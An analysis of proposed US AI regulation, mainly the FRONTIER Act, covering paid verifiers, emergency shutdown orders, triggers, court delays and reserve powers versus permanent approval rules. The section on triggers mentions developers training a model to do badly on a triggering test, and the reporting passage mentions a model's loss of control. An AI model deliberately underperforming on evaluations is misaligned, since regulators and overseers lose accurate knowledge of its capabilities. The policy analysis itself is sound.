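Developers pay the verifiers, which is an obvious problem. Suppose five verifiers each have an independent 80% chance of spotting a flaw. If the government assigns one at random, the flaw gets through 20% of the time. If the developer can find out which verifiers would miss the flaw and hire one of them, it gets through about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5). Anthropic's June plan tried to prevent this with a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies. The FRONTIER Act lets developers hire their own verifiers and relies on conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing a licence. Few companies are large enough to need a verifier, so losing a single client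 could ruin a verifier's business.

Private certifiers can miss fraud. European law let them approve medical device manufacturers, and for more than a decade the German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French breast implant maker. PIP was secretly filling many of its implants with industrial silicone. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

A public supervisor for AI verifiers would need enough expertise to judge whether a verifier's methods are good enough and to notice when new models make them obsolete, which the FRONTIER Act lists as a reason to revoke a licence. It would also need to understand a 72-hour warning well enough to act on it. The bill makes supervision harder by asking verifiers to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. No test can settle that, because it depends on how much danger society should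 accept in return for benefits such as faster medical research.

Lawsuits would add little pressure on verifiers to be careful. The bill protects them from being sued over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. One reason is that a small firm could hardly insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster. But the protection leaves the government as almost the only body that can punish careless verification.

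Many safety groups want the government to have a larger role. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they treated binding government standards as a minimum requirement and wanted compulsory independent audits. The Institute for Security and Technology found a similar weakness in OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation. The proposal specified how state laws would be overridden in far more detail than the test methods, danger thresholds and assessors that the rest of it depended on.

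### Would the power work when somebody needed it?

A developer that knows which test will trigger a rule can avoid running the test properly, or train a model to do badly on it. Independent testers can make this harder by using unpublished versions of the test and examining internal models. A rule with more than one trigger, such as a test result, a serious incident or a warning from a verifier, is also harder to game. Computing power is a poor trigger by itself because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less of it.

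Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could act too late. Companies would have to report a theft of model weights or a loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, but the Secretary could issue an emergency order only for an imminent catastrophe. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that the government could therefore see a lot but act only on large events. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, would have been reportable, but an official might have struggled to show that it threatened 50 lives or a billion dollars.

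Reserve powers could be graduated, so that a minor failure leads to extra tests, a serious one to a corrective order, and only the worst to a shutdown. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as laboratories follow stricter rules for more dangerous germs. Officials who can take a small step are less likely to wait until they are certain before acting. But small steps are also easier to misuse, so each needs its own standard of evidence.

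A well-designed power is useless if officials are reluctant to use it. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in many countries gained the power to make banks hold extra capital during booms. The Bank of England raised its requirement to 1% in 2018 and cut it to zero when the pandemic arrived. The Federal Reserve had a similar power but left its requirement at zero throughout the long American expansion.

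A single official can act quickly but can also act out of spite or for political ends. American banking law offers a compromise. Regulators can protect depositors beyond the normal limits when a bank's failure threatens the financial system, but only if two-thirds of each of the boards of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Federal Reserve agree, along with the Treasury Secretary, who must first consult the president. In March 2023 they agreed two days after Silicon Valley Bank failed. An AI law could likewise require both the Commerce Secretary and the head of an independent testing body to sign an order, though this would offer little protection if the president could dismiss both of them.

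**Failing on first use.** Congress created that banking power in 1991, and regulators did not use it until 2008. It still worked, partly because FDIC staff had plenty of practice from closing ordinary banks in most years. An AI agency would have few ordinary cases during a plateau, so exercises would matter more. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* asks whether anyone has ever tested the shutdown procedures that current proposals assume. A useful exercise would require a real company to withdraw a model from a test group of customers, while officials wrote the order and defended it before a retired judge. It might reveal that a hospital relied on the model and had no substitute.

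**Waiting for a court.** Anthropic's draft gives companies the strongest protection. American judges can issue temporary orders within days, although a trial takes months. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. A judge soon issued a temporary order blocking publication and granted a longer injunction later that month. The court acted fast enough, but its order could not stop others who knew the secret, and the government dropped the case that September after a newspaper published similar information.

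In the earlier worked example, each year of delay in an emergency cost $20 billion. At that rate, two weeks in court would cost about $770 million in an emergency, or an expected $15 million a year if the annual chance of an emergency is 2%. That is a low price for protection against abuse if the harm builds up gradually. But two weeks is far too long if a developer is about to publish a dangerous model's weights, so the law would need to let a judge freeze the release before hearing arguments. The standard of proof may matter more than speed, because a judge could reject the government's case within a day if nobody could yet prove that a catastrophe was imminent.

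Automatic expiry is meant to prevent a temporary restriction from becoming permanent, but its record is mixed. A national emergency in the United States ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year since. The FRONTIER Act is stricter because each 90-day renewal of an order needs a new written finding that a court can review, but it does not limit the number of renewals. A legislature could require its own vote after the second or third renewal.

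### Reserve powers against a permanent rule

A reserve power costs much less than a permanent approval rule while AI is on a plateau, but it is rarely free, because most of the proposals also require audits and reports. Without testers or incident reports, a power to shut down models would cost even less, but officials would have little idea when to use it.

For open models, a permanent rule still has an advantage over an emergency order, which may arrive after people have downloaded the weights. The FRONTIER Act extends its orders to modified copies of a model, but binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. The release ban in the plateau example narrows this gap because the developer's own test result triggers it, but it still depends on the developer having run the right test.

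If officials do nothing, a permanent rule keeps a model off the market, while a reserve power lets it through. A regulator that wanted to punish a company could therefore quietly delay approval under a permanent rule by asking for more information, but under a law like the FRONTIER Act it would have to sign an order and give reasons. A regulator that wanted to help a company could do so under a reserve power by ignoring a warning. Critics who mainly fear a vindictive government have good reason to prefer the reserve power, while those who mainly fear capture by the industry may prefer a permanent rule, because it forces officials to put their approval in writing.
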